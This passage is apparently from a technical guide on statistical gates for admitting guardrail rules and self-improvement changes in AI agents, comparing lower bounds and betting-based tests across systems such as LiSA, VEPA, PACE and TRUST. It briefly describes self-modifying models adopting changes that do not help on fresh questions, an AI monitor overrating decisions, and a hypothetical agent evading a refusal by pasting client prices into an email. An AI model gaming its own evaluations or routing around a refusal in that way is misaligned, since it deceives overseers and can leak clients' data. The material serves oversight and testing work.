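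Hoeffding's bound was only one cause, because the gate also allowed for an unlimited series of candidates and for mistakes by the program that scored them. When that program overrated updates by 0.25, a gate with no allowance for scoring mistakes accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, while Lonkar's gate accepted none. But an operator with right-or-wrong labels has little reason to use Hoeffding's bound, because exact methods exist.

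The Clopper–Pearson bound is one of these, and it needs no prior. It is the accuracy at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur with probability *δ*. Without contradictions it equals *δ*^(1/*n*), so it needs one more case than the Beta bound to reach the same value. The Beta bound always equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for a record with one more supporting case, so using the uniform prior has the same effect as adding that case. *RubricWorld* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate the smallest sample that could pass, and marks the result "unsupported" if there are fewer cases. An operator who does this calculation first can avoid starting an audit that is too small to admit any rule.

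The Wilson bound is a close approximation that people can calculate by hand. It is the value *L* that satisfies:

observed accuracy − *L* = *z* × √(*L*(1 − *L*)/*n*)

For *δ* = 0.05, *z* is 1.645. The older Wald method puts the observed accuracy inside the square root instead of *L*. This fails for a perfect record, because the square root becomes zero and the lower bound is 100% even after one case. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals to avoid this problem, because its samples were small and many of its rates were close to zero.

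### The bound for the narrow rule

Suppose a reviewer labels all 50 of the month's shares that meet the narrow rule's condition and finds that the rule would have been right in 38. Its accuracy for that month is exactly 76%. The operator needs the lower bound to judge the rule's accuracy in future months, for which these 50 shares are only a sample.

| Method | 1 right of 1 | 50 right of 50 | 38 right of 50 |
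|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Wald | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Wilson | 27% | 95% | 65% |
| Beta | 22% | 94% | 65% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| Hoeffding | below 0 | 83% | 59% |

With 50 cases, the Wilson, Beta and Clopper–Pearson bounds agree to within about a percentage point, so the choice among them hardly matters. It matters more with only a handful of cases, but no method can provide much assurance from so few.

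A bound of 65% is enough for a threshold of 0.55 and too low for 0.70. To find out how many more cases would help, the operator can use a result from Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, a system that uses Wilson bounds to decide which lessons agents should share. Rearranged, it gives the number of cases needed if the observed accuracy stays the same:

cases needed = *z*² × threshold × (1 − threshold)/(observed accuracy − threshold)²

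At 76% observed accuracy, a threshold of 0.55 needs about 15 cases and 0.70 needs about 160. A threshold of 0.75 needs about 5,000, which the office would take more than eight years to collect. If the rule's true accuracy is 76%, no amount of evidence will get it past 0.80. With a threshold that high, the operator should stop collecting labels and improve the rule, perhaps by finding out what the 12 proper shares had in common.

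A failed test can therefore mean that the rule is bad or that there is too little evidence. Lonkar recommends recording the two outcomes separately, although neither lets the change take effect. The audit of 60 random shares produced one of each. The broad rule had 2 cases for it and 58 against, so its accuracy is very probably below about 10% and the operator can reject it. The narrow rule had 2 for and 1 against, which is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90%, so the operator should keep that rule on file.

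Using the wrong denominator can make any of these bounds look better than it should. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a checker that made no mistakes on 271 altered test cases, 209 of them defective and 62 acceptable. An earlier version of the paper divided by all 271 and concluded that the checker accepts at most 1.4% of defective cases. A checker can wrongly accept only defective cases, so the correct denominator is 209 and the limit is 1.8%. The same mistake would be worse in the office. The narrow rule leads to 14 wrong decisions in 1,000 shares, so dividing by all the shares would give a lower bound of about 98%, even though most of those shares don't meet the rule's condition and so provide no evidence about its accuracy.

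### LiSA's gate and what it guarantees

Kim and colleagues apply the Beta bound, with *δ* = 0.05, to each of LiSA's broad policies. The guardrail can use a policy only if its bound is at least 0.55. A policy with no contradictions needs five supporting cases, because four give a bound of 0.549. It needs seven with one contradiction, nine with two, 11 with three and 15 with five. In the simulation, two policies each had two contradictions, but the one with 170 supporting cases had a bound of 0.96 and the one with 47 had a bound of 0.88.

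For each new case, LiSA looks up similar policies and gives a language model at most two that have passed the gate, along with up to two local rules that aren't gated. The model then decides whether any of them apply. If LiSA finds nothing suitable, the original guardrail decides alone. The gate therefore limits which broad policies reach the model, but the model can still ignore a good policy or misapply one.

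Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for each policy that passes, which takes two steps:

1. The lower bound is at least the threshold *τ*, so the probability that the policy's accuracy is below *τ* is at most *δ*.
2. If the accuracy is at least *τ*, the error rate is at most 1 − *τ*. Otherwise it is at most 1, and this has a probability of at most *δ*. The expected error rate is therefore at most (1 − *τ*) + *δ*.

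At the default settings, this limit on the expected error is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, the error rate of a coin flip. The policies LiSA admits are usually better than that. A policy that has just qualified with five supporting cases and no contradictions has an expected error rate of 1/7, or 14%. The expected error comes close to the limit only for policies with a lot of mixed evidence, such as one that has been right in 56% of several thousand cases. An operator who wants a meaningful guarantee has to raise the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the expected error is at most 15%, but a policy without contradictions needs 28 supporting cases to qualify.

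Some good policies may also get stuck below the threshold. The guardrail never applies a policy below the threshold, so the policy gets no feedback from use and can gain evidence only when LiSA merges it with a similar new one.

### VEPA's limit on error

VEPA avoids that problem by running every rule, active or not, on all the labelled events collected so far. Nguyen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the rule's error rate and activate the rule if that bound is at most 0.05. This is the same as requiring a lower bound of at least 0.95 on accuracy, because the error rate is one minus the accuracy.

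Nguyen and colleagues set *δ* to 0.5 instead of 0.05, so their "upper bound" is the median, and the true error rate is as likely to be above it as below. Their threshold is therefore less strict than a comparison with LiSA's 0.55 suggests. The table shows how many supporting cases a rule needs under each setting.

| Contradictions | Supports needed, *δ* = 0.5 (VEPA's default) | Supports needed, *δ* = 0.05 |
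|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 58 |
| 1 | 32 | 91 |
| 2 | 51 | 121 |

A rule with 13 supporting cases and no contradictions has a 49% probability of exceeding the 5% error limit, and its error rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their setting isn't conservative. They chose it so that the set of active rules could grow quickly with little feedback. The choice is debatable for VEPA in particular, because an active rule decides the case and no language model can overrule it.

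Making *δ* stricter requires relatively few extra cases. With the threshold at 0.95, reducing *δ* from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the number of cases needed for a rule without contradictions from 58 to 89. Keeping *δ* at 0.05 and raising the threshold to 0.99 increases it to 298. An operator who wants more safety can therefore reach greater certainty about a moderate threshold much sooner than they can reach a very high threshold.

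### Setting a threshold from costs

A threshold should reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let *A* be the cost of a false allow and *R* the cost of a false refusal. Consider a rule that refuses actions the agent would otherwise carry out, and let *a* be its accuracy. With the rule, the expected cost per matching case is (1 − *a*) × *R*, because the rule sometimes stops a proper action. Without it, the expected cost is *a* × *A*, because every improper action goes ahead. The rule is worth having if its accuracy is above the point where these are equal:

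break-even accuracy for a refusal rule = *R*/(*A* + *R*)

For a rule that allows actions the guardrail would otherwise refuse, the costs change places and the break-even accuracy is *A*/(*A* + *R*).

| One leak is as bad as | Refusal rule breaks even at | Allow rule breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 delayed file | 50% | 50% |
| 4 delayed files | 20% | 80% |
| 9 delayed files | 10% | 90% |
| 19 delayed files | 5% | 95% |
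| 99 delayed files | 1% | 99% |

If leaks are worse than delays, a refusal rule can be wrong most of the time and still be worthwhile. The broad rule, which is 4% accurate, is better than no rule if a leak is more than 24 times as bad as a delayed file. But the operator also has the narrow rule, which stops 38 of the 40 leaks. Replacing it with the broad rule would stop two more leaks and delay another 948 proper files, so the change makes sense only if a leak is more than 474 times as bad as a delay. The operator can't see this by checking each rule against a threshold, because that only compares the rule with having no rule.

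Both LiSA and VEPA can use separate thresholds for refusing and allowing, but both teams set them equal in their experiments. VEPA's threshold of 0.95 is the break-even point for allow rules if a leak is as bad as 19 delays, and for refusal rules if a delay is as bad as 19 leaks, so no single weighting of the two harms justifies it for both. Kim and colleagues say they have not shown that separate thresholds give an operator calibrated control over the balance between the two errors. In their simulations, the policies that passed the gate often became so well supported within the 5 to 10 simulated days that moving the thresholds revealed little. A real office, where evidence accumulates more slowly and reporters disagree more, would be a better test.

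An operator who wanted only to minimise expected loss would compare the break-even accuracy with an average estimate like the one in *Bayesian-Agent*, and would not need a lower bound. The argument for extra caution is that a wrong rule, once admitted, affects every matching case until someone notices the error, whereas an excluded rule can still be admitted next month. But each month without the narrow rule allows 38 leaks and avoids 12 delays. While evidence accumulates, the operator could have a person approve the shares that meet the rule's condition, which would stop the leaks and produce the missing labels.

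Low thresholds for refusal rules are risky if the counts come from complaints. One supporting report gives a lower bound of 22%, so with a threshold of 10% the first reported leak would be enough to prohibit all sharing. The audit gives the broad rule a lower bound of only about 1%. An operator who sets the threshold below 50% should therefore count only cases from a random sample.

Mistaken labels limit how high a useful threshold can be. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a 95% accurate rule agrees with only 86% of the labels, so the operator should require a lower bound of 0.86 on agreement. VEPA doesn't make this adjustment. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with flipped labels, a perfect rule could become active early by luck, but would eventually exceed the 5% limit as labels accumulated.

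### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. The privacy simulations lasted ten days with 50 cases a day, and the harmful-request simulation lasted five days with 60 cases a day. At the end of each day, LiSA received the correct label for every case it had got wrong and updated its policies. The team then tested it on separate cases, 500 for each privacy set and 116 for the harmful-request set. They repeated everything five times and measured F1, a score that falls when the guardrail wrongly allows or wrongly refuses a request. They calculated F1 separately for allowing and refusing, then averaged the two so that both counted equally.

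They also flipped 20% of the corrected labels at random to imitate unreliable users. All versions in this table had the same two-level memory, made up of broad policies and local rules, and differed only in the gate.

| Gate on broad policies | F1 with 20% of labels flipped | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.044 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.883 | 0.032 |
| Beta lower bound | 0.917 | 0.025 |

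The original guardrail scored 0.818 without any learning. Gating on observed accuracy provided almost half of the improvement over having no gate, and accounting for the amount of evidence provided the rest. This second gain, 0.034, is less certain because it is a little under two standard errors if the five runs with each gate are treated as independent. With correct labels, the gate hardly changed LiSA's average score, which was 0.962 with it and 0.959 without it, but scores varied about half as much between runs with the gate. The small difference makes sense because a gate can help only if there are bad policies to keep out, and correct reports produce fewer of them.

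But the simulated noise was unlike most real mistakes. LiSA received reports only about cases it had got wrong, and each case had only two possible answers, so a flipped label always matched the guardrail's own decision. A simple program could have detected every false report by comparing the two. The simulation never included a person complaining about a correct decision, as an account manager who dislikes freelancers would.

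Liao and colleagues tested a gate on an easier problem, in which agents shared lessons about household tasks in a simulated environment. They admitted a lesson if its Wilson bound was at least 0.35, so two supporting episodes and no contradicting ones were enough. Using the bound instead of observed accuracy, with the same threshold, reduced the shared memory from 736 lessons to 426 and raised the success rate by 2.27 percentage points in familiar rooms and 1.43 in new ones. These gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs in the team's main experiment.

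Another of their tests is a reason to doubt that the gate caused the gains, though there is stronger evidence that it saves space. Lowering the Wilson threshold to 0.25 increased the memory to about 735 lessons, almost as many as without the Wilson bound, but the success rate stayed similar. A lesson with one supporting episode scores 0.27, so most of the extra lessons had probably worked only once.

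Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on a mix of cases from three safety and security benchmarks, removing one component at a time. Removing the evidence gate, so that every verified rule took effect immediately, lowered the final F1 by 0.03. Replacing the search for balanced patches with a simpler one lowered it by 0.04. Removing the verifier, the program that rejects invalid and contradictory rules, lowered it by 0.13. In this test, checking that the rules were consistent improved F1 much more than counting the cases behind them.

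The test may underestimate the gate's benefit, because the team counted every case without an applicable rule as a mistake. A gate makes such cases more common by keeping rules inactive until they have enough support, but in practice another guardrail could decide those cases. The lenient *δ* may also have contributed to the small effect, since a gate that admits rules after 13 clean cases keeps out fewer bad rules than a stricter gate would.

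VEPA's results on new cases suggest its error estimates were too optimistic. On the events its active rules covered, it finished with an F1 of 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another. Both benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of actions to allow and to refuse, so rules that were wrong 5% of the time should score about 0.95. The scores include earlier rounds, when the rules had less evidence, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some of the errors may come from the language model that fills in the event records. Others probably arise because VEPA uses the same cases to write a rule and to count its support. VEPA still scored better than the other guardrails on the same events, so its rules were useful even though they exceeded their stated error limit.

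Neither team tested what happens when people notice some mistakes more readily than others. LiSA received feedback on every mistake it made, and VEPA received labels for a random half of all events. When Nguyen and colleagues gave VEPA labels for only 5% of events, its F1 fell modestly, from 0.86 to 0.79, but those events were still chosen at random. In an office where people report 75% of false refusals and 10% of leaks, the missing labels would mostly be for leaks, which are the evidence against allowing more.

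## What a lower bound does not protect against

The Beta lower bound assumes that the cases used to compute it are a fair sample and independent of one another, that the operator tests one rule once, and that future cases will resemble past ones. When one of these assumptions fails, the formula still returns a number that looks no different from a valid bound.

### Biased cases

All 20 reports in the office's inbox support the broad rule, which prohibits sharing any file with contractors. These reports give the rule a lower bound of 0.87, although it is right in only 4% of cases. A year of reports at the same rate would raise the bound to 0.99.

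The usual signs of unequal reporting are an inbox in which every label is the same and a wide gap between the inbox and an audit. The best remedy is to count only cases drawn at random. Unequal reporting multiplies a rule's true odds by the ratio of the two reporting rates, so an operator without an audit can still adjust the bound by dividing its odds by that ratio. The unrounded bound of 0.867 means odds of 6.5 to 1. If people are at most 5 times as likely to report a leak as a proper share, the true odds are at least 1.3 to 1, or 57%. With a ratio of 18 the bound falls to 27%, and with the ratio of 500 from the office example it falls to about 1%.

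### Dependent cases

Ten supporting reports give a lower bound of 0.76, but if they all describe the same leak, they count as one case and the bound is only 0.22. Merging duplicates fixes this. Separate events with something in common are harder to correct for. Suppose the 50 labelled shares that meet the narrow rule's condition came from ten clients, five from each. If results for the same client have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for effective votes counts each client's five shares as about 2.3 independent ones, so the 50 count as about 23. The rule was right in 76% of them, but its lower bound falls from 65% to 59%.

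The operator can check whether the evidence is concentrated in one source by leaving out the client, day or reporter with the most cases and recalculating the bound. If the rule no longer passes, most of the evidence came from that client, day or reporter.

### Many candidates

A rule that is no better than a coin flip has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of being right in all of its first five cases. Five supporting cases without a contradiction are enough to pass LiSA's default gate. LiSA drafts up to three broad policies a night. If it drafted 30 such rules in ten days, the chance that at least one would pass on its first five cases is 61%.

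The share of worthless rules among those in force can be higher than expected from these figures. Suppose 90 of 100 draft rules are worthless, right only half the time, and the other 10 are right 95% of the time. After five cases each, the gate would admit about three of the worthless rules and eight of the good ones, so more than a quarter of the admitted rules would be worthless.

Testing repeatedly on the same cases has a similar effect. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept every change that raised their score on the same 40 questions. In one experiment, no large improvement was available, but the models' answers varied at random. The models still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement on 120 fresh questions. An employee does the same thing by rewording a rejected rule until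 it passes on the same cases.

Two warning signs are that accepted rules do worse on new cases than on the cases used to accept them, and that nobody knows how many candidates failed. The operator should therefore log every test, including abandoned ones, and divide the permitted error among them. Dividing *δ* = 0.05 among 30 candidates raises LiSA's requirement from five straight supporting cases to ten, which is a modest added burden.

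### Repeated looks

An operator who checks the bound after every report gives a bad rule many chances to pass. A coin-flip rule would pass LiSA's gate about 2% of the time if the operator checked it once, after 20 cases, but would pass at least once about 8% of the time if the operator checked after each of the 20. A rule whose accuracy is exactly at the threshold will eventually pass if the operator keeps checking.

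LiSA applies its gate each time it looks up a policy, so later contradictions can remove a policy that passed by luck. Until then, it can influence decisions.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that collecting more cases after a failed test and repeating the same calculation is not valid. Rules that pass and soon drop back below the threshold are a symptom of this problem. One remedy is to fix the number of cases beforehand and test only when that number is reached. An operator who wants to check at any time needs a test that remains valid under repeated checks.

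### Tests that allow any number of looks

One such test works like a series of bets. The operator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, before each case, bets half of the current amount at even odds that the rule will be right. A supporting case multiplies the money by 1.5 and a contradiction multiplies it by 0.5. The operator admits the rule if the money ever reaches 20.

If the rule is a coin flip, the bets are fair and the average amount stays at 1. At most one coin-flip rule in 20 can ever reach 20 units, because otherwise the average would be above 1. This 5% limit holds however often the operator looks and whenever they stop. Statisticians call the accumulated amount an e-value. Reaching 20 takes eight supporting cases without a contradiction, ten with one contradiction and 11 with two, so the test needs only a few more cases than LiSA's gate.

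Higher thresholds require more cases. A test of whether accuracy exceeds 95% must use betting odds that are fair for a rule that is right 95% of the time, so each supporting case wins very little. If half the money is bet on each case, a perfect rule needs 116 cases to pass. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs 59, but it is valid only if the data are checked once.

A confidence sequence uses the same idea to produce a lower bound after every case. It works as if each possible accuracy had its own gambler, betting that this accuracy is wrong. The bound is the lowest accuracy whose gambler has not yet reached 20 units. With 95% probability, no bound in the sequence exceeds the true accuracy. In a simple version that spreads the bets evenly over all accuracies, 38 correct decisions out of 50 give a lower bound of 55%, compared with 65% for a bound designed to be calculated only once.

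These methods correct for repeated looks at the data but not for bias in which cases are included. For example, if the operator bet on the broad rule using the 20 reports in the inbox, a starting stake of 1 unit would grow to more than 3,300 even if those reports were a biased sample.

### Preventing any mistake or limiting their share

An operator who tests many rules must also decide whether to limit the chance of error for each rule or across all of them. PACE applies the betting test to each change separately. It runs the old and new versions on the same questions and counts only those that exactly one version gets right. At its default setting, a change that is no better than the old version has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, but the number of wrongly accepted changes can grow as the system tests more.

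The Statistical Gödel Machine is much stricter. It is named after a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful, but Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence. They limit the chance that, during the whole run, the system accepts even one change that does not improve it. If that limit is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. A failed test also uses up its share, and restarting the system does not restore it.

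*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, a method for agents that revise their own prompts, memory and tools. TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. It starts with an error budget and uses part of it on each test. Every accepted change makes later tests easier to pass, because one mistake among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. A language model can assign larger error allowances to changes it considers promising, and the guarantee holds even if the model judges them badly.

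The table shows the amount each method would require at the tenth test and how many consecutive supporting cases would reach it with half-stake bets at even odds. The TRUST figures assume 30 rounds with the budget split evenly across them.

| Method | What it limits | Limit | Amount required | Cases in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting a given change that is no better | 5% | 20 | 8 |
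| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of accepting any such change in the whole run | 5% | 2,200 | 19 |
| TRUST, nothing accepted yet | Expected share of accepted changes that are much worse | 30% | 100 | 12 |
| TRUST, four changes accepted | The same | 30% | 20 | 8 |

The strictest method can reject most useful changes. Wu and colleagues calculated that an improvement of 0.10 in one of their simulations had a 29% chance of acceptance with an allowance of 5%, and less than a 5% chance with the tenth test's allowance.

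They also simulated 2,000 runs in which a system adjusted the settings of a numerical program. When it accepted any change that looked better on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such mistakes and finished with a slightly higher success rate, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but used 8.9 times as many comparisons. Separate 5% tests also made no mistakes, with fewer comparisons. In noisier simulations, the Statistical Gödel Machine made mistakes in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3% to 4% for the separate tests. Nearly all the mistakes it avoided were changes that made no difference, and it accepted fewer useful changes.

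Gao and colleagues compared the methods on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two language models. They ran each method five times on each combination of benchmark and model, for a total of 30 runs per method. Each run had 30 rounds of proposed changes, 200 questions for deciding on those changes and 300 separate questions for measuring the results.

| Method | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Useful changes accepted | Average final gain |
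|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 7 to 9% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 points |

Figures are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. PACE accepted about 8% of useful changes. TRUST had the highest gain in four of the six combinations. Accepting every higher score had the highest gain in one of the other two, by almost five points, and its average gain was only about one point below TRUST's. Its progress was less steady, though, with a largest drop from an earlier peak that averaged 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three changes in total across all their runs. Both used conservative bounds instead of the betting test that Wu and colleagues used in their own simulations, so the strict allowance was probably not the only cause of the few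 acceptances.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under the guarantee, a change is bad only if it lowers performance by at least 10 points, and up to 30% of accepted changes can be bad on average. Three accepted changes that each lowered performance by 9 points would not count as bad. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same questions, and Gao and colleagues do not know how to determine the right size of that correction from data.

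An operator can limit the chance of accepting even one bad rule, or limit the share of accepted rules that are bad. The choice should depend on whether the operator can undo a mistake. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, follows the Statistical Gödel Machine in limiting the chance of any false acceptance, on the grounds that an accepted change is irreversible. This approach suits a rule that allows an agent to delete clients' records. For a rule that delays files and takes a minute to withdraw, limiting the share of bad rules is usually enough.

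### Changed conditions

Evidence about a rule describes the system that produced the evidence. If the office switches to a new model, hires different contractors or reorganises its files, last year's cases still count in the bound. A rule with a long record of support also takes more contradictions to deactivate. Under VEPA's default test, a rule with 200 supporting cases and no contradictions stays active until the tenth contradiction, while a rule with 13 supporting cases becomes inactive after one.

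The rule itself can change the conditions. Once the agent refuses to give client-marked files to contractors without an agreement, colleagues may stop marking files, or contractors may quickly sign agreements. Sengupta notes that most guarantees for learning systems assume the system does not influence the data. When this assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the guarantee no longer supports it.

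The operator can check for this problem by comparing the rule's accuracy on recent and older cases. If the two differ, the operator should calculate the bound from recent cases only. The operator can also subtract an allowance for change from the bound, as *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does in its guarantee. If up to 10% of the mix of cases may have changed, a lower bound of 65% becomes 55%. The operator cannot determine the size of this allowance from old data, and so has to keep collecting new labels.

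### Hidden outcomes

When a rule refuses an action, nobody sees what would have happened if the action had gone ahead. In the office example, the narrow rule refused 50 actions in a month, and 9 people complained. If the operator counts only the complaints, the rule has 9 contradictions and no supporting cases. Treating silence as support adds 41 supporting cases, which puts agreement at 82%, although the rule's true accuracy is 76%.

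In LiSA's simulation, Kim and colleagues give feedback only on mistakes, so a policy gains no support when the guardrail follows it and is right.

A reviewer can often judge a refused file share from the file and the contractor's agreement, so reviewing a random sample of refusals solves most of the problem. But some outcomes depend on what people would have done next, such as whether a customer would have objected to a message. To learn those outcomes, the operator has to allow a few randomly chosen actions that would otherwise be refused, which is reasonable only if a mistake would do little harm.

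### Mistakes by the evaluator

Even a perfect sample is misleading if whoever labels it favours the new rule. Lonkar proposes measuring this bias and subtracting it. The operator stops changing the candidate rule, scores it on fresh cases with the usual evaluator, and then checks a separate fresh sample with a more trusted method, such as a panel of reviewers. The lower bound is the improvement according to the evaluator, minus the amount by which the evaluator overrated it, minus an allowance for chance error in each sample.

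Suppose an AI monitor's scores show that a new rule improves decisions by 10 percentage points, and reviewers find that those scores overstate the improvement by 4 points. With 1,000 cases in each sample and a 5% chance of error allowed for each, Hoeffding's bound subtracts 8 more points for the monitor's sample and 15 for the reviewers' sample, so the rule fails the test. The second deduction is larger because the difference between two improvement scores can vary more than either score.

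Each candidate needs its own check, because a change can affect how well the evaluator works. For example, a new instruction might make the agent explain its decisions more confidently, and the monitor might then rate those decisions higher even if they are no better. The result is also only as reliable as the trusted method. If the reviewers share the account manager's dislike of freelancers, the correction will not reveal it.

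### When a strict gate costs too much

A gate that rejects every rule never admits a bad one, so a low error rate alone is little evidence that a gate is useful. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, showed this with a simulated robot that learned to push objects. The robot learned ten tasks one after another, and a gate checked whether each update improved its performance on the current task without making the robot more than 5 points worse at earlier ones.

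In the first comparison, different gates had the same 256 opportunities to update, with 2,000 test trials for each. A gate based on Hoeffding's bound admitted none. A paired gate, which compared the old and new versions in the same situations, admitted 81 (31.6%), none of which broke the requirements. With 20,000 trials, the paired gate admitted 229, while the Hoeffding gate still admitted none.

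In an example with three comparisons, the Hoeffding gate needs 4,229 pairs of trials per comparison, even if the old and new versions behave identically every time. The paired gate needs 117 because it accounts for how rarely the results differ.

In separate runs, each gate's decisions affected what the robot learned next.

| How the robot adopted updates | Opportunities used | Final success |
|---|---|---|
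| Never | 0% | 31.4% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% |
| Always, with training on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% |
| Always, with training on old and new tasks | 100% | 100% |

Having no gate gave the best result, but only because the updates were already good. When training covered only the new task, the robot forgot the earlier ones, and adopting every update was worse than adopting none. The simulation was also very simple, with one action per trial and no physical robot. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how often a gate rejects good updates. Ma and Wu recommend counting the rounds in which at least one good update was available and reporting the share in which the gate adopted none of them, which was 60.4% for the paired gate.

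An office has an advantage over the robot because a rule that runs as ordinary code affects only cases that meet its condition, while retraining can change any of a robot's behaviour. The narrow rule cannot change the other 950 shares, so the operator does not need to test them.

Strict gates can also stop a good system from improving. Cai and colleagues analyse a gate that requires the improvement on failed tasks to exceed the largest loss it permits on tasks that used to succeed. The office's agent handles 96% of shares correctly. If the gate permits a 5-point loss on those shares, the largest permitted loss is 4.8 points overall. A rule could gain at most 4 points by fixing the remaining shares, so no rule could pass. The remedy is to measure each candidate's actual loss instead of assuming the maximum.

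### When delay costs more than a bad rule

Whether to wait depends on how likely the rule is to be good, how long the evidence will take to collect, and how quickly someone would notice a bad rule. Suppose a leak is as bad as four delayed files. If the narrow rule works as expected, it prevents 38 leaks and delays 12 proper files a month, a net benefit equal to avoiding 140 delayed files. If the rule is bad, suppose it delays 50 proper files a month and prevents no leaks.

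If the evidence takes three months to collect, waiting forgoes a benefit of 420 if the rule is good. If someone would notice and remove a bad rule within a month, adopting one now causes a loss of 50. Adopting the rule now is therefore better if the probability that it is good exceeds 50/(420 + 50), or 11%, which is far less certainty than a lower-bound gate would require.

This reasoning supports quickly adopting rules that restrict an agent, because people usually notice a false refusal, but not rules that allow more, because leaks can stay hidden for months and the operator cannot take back a leaked file. Robots present the same problem, since restoring the old software does not repair a damaged object (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*).

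AIR writes a rule immediately after an incident. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, incidents involving a coding agent fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 over three rounds as the system added and refined its rules. But the count does not include harmless actions that the rules blocked, and a rule that blocked everything would also have reduced incidents to zero.

A provisional rule can provide much of the protection without this risk. A person can approve or refuse each of the 50 shares a month that match the narrow rule. At five minutes each, this takes about four hours a month and produces a label for every share, whether or not anyone would have complained. The operator can also give the rule an expiry date so that it does not become permanent because everyone forgot about it.

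The person reviewing a held share knows that the rule flagged it and may refuse it for that reason, so their decisions are not entirely independent evidence. As a check, a second reviewer can label a few of the held shares, mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which ones the rule flagged.

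## Testing a rule before and after release

A rule that passes a gate has usually been right on the labelled cases, but it may still prevent few failures in use. Zhang (2026), in *From Software Factory to Solution Factory*, cites a preregistered study of 880 code changes in which an AI agent decided which new rules a coding system should adopt. The agent accepted 55 of the 89 proposed rules, yet the system did no better on new review comments or hidden tests. An operator therefore has to test the rule's effects, first on past events, where a mistake does no harm, and then on a growing share of live events.

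### Replaying past events

In a replay, the operator runs the old and new versions on recorded events and compares their decisions. The office could replay all 1,000 of last month's shares under the narrow rule, which refuses to send client-marked files to contractors without an agreement.

The comparison is fair only if the replay tests the rule on the data the system had at the time. Suppose the price list had no client mark when the agent sent it to the designer, and the account manager added one after the leak. A replay that uses today's mark would show the rule stopping a leak it would have missed. If the designer has since signed an agreement, using today's register would cause the opposite error, showing the rule missing a leak it would have stopped.

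Ghosh and colleagues, whose Diviner system investigates outages at Meta, give both versions the original alert, the tool responses saved at the time and the procedures in force then. They withhold the later review because it contains the answer. An operator doing the same has to save this material while the agent works, since nobody can recover it afterwards.

A replay also can't recreate live permissions, overloaded services or delays. And once a new rule changes one of the agent's steps, the log no longer shows what would have happened next. For example, the agent might respond to a refusal by pasting the client's prices into an email. Replay is therefore a good test only of the rule's first decision. Even when an update passes, Ghosh and colleagues would want to compare the old and new versions on later incidents, which nobody had used for drafting or replay, before concluding that the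 update helps.

### Checking what already worked

Next, the operator runs the new version on a fixed set of cases that the system handled correctly before the change. For the office, this set should include ordinary file shares, cases that earlier rules fixed, and cases close to the new rule's boundary, such as a client-marked file for a contractor with a valid agreement.

Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026), in *REPORT-OPS*, set a numerical limit on regressions. Their agent writes reports on the operation of a supercomputing centre, following written rules about the evidence each claim needs. When a report is wrong, a language model proposes a small change to the rules, and a person accepts or rejects it without editing it. Under three conditions set in advance, a change had to correct at least 10% of the failures that prompted it, avoid lowering the pass rate on related cases, and break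 at most 10% of the cases that had passed before. Over five rounds with three models, 10 of 15 updates met all three conditions.

| Treatment of the rules | Targeted failures corrected | Previously correct cases broken |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 2.56% | 3.03% |
| Changes without the automatic tests | 91.17% | 6.06% |
| Changes with the automatic tests | 91.17% | 0% |

About 3% of correct cases broke even when nobody changed the rules, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. An operator should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one, so that this variation isn't mistaken for damage from the new rule. The zero in the last row is encouraging but probably involved some luck, since even leaving the rules unchanged did worse. The differences are also tiny, as 3.03% and 6.06% are what one and two broken cases in 33 would give.

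A 10% limit would be lax for the office because it would let a rule stop 96 of the month's 960 proper shares, while the narrow rule stops 12. But a much stricter limit needs a larger test set. A rule has to be tested on about 300 cases without breaking any to show that it breaks fewer than 1%.

For some mistakes, the allowed number should be zero. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tests customer-support assistants on a fixed set of cases and blocks any version that violates a policy, such as the ban on asking for passwords, however well it scores otherwise. To check the test itself, Maiorano submitted a version with key safety instructions removed. Policy compliance fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the test blocked the version. Almost any test would catch such a large fall, but an operator can run the same check with a subtler flaw, such as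 a copy of the narrow rule that ignores one contractor.

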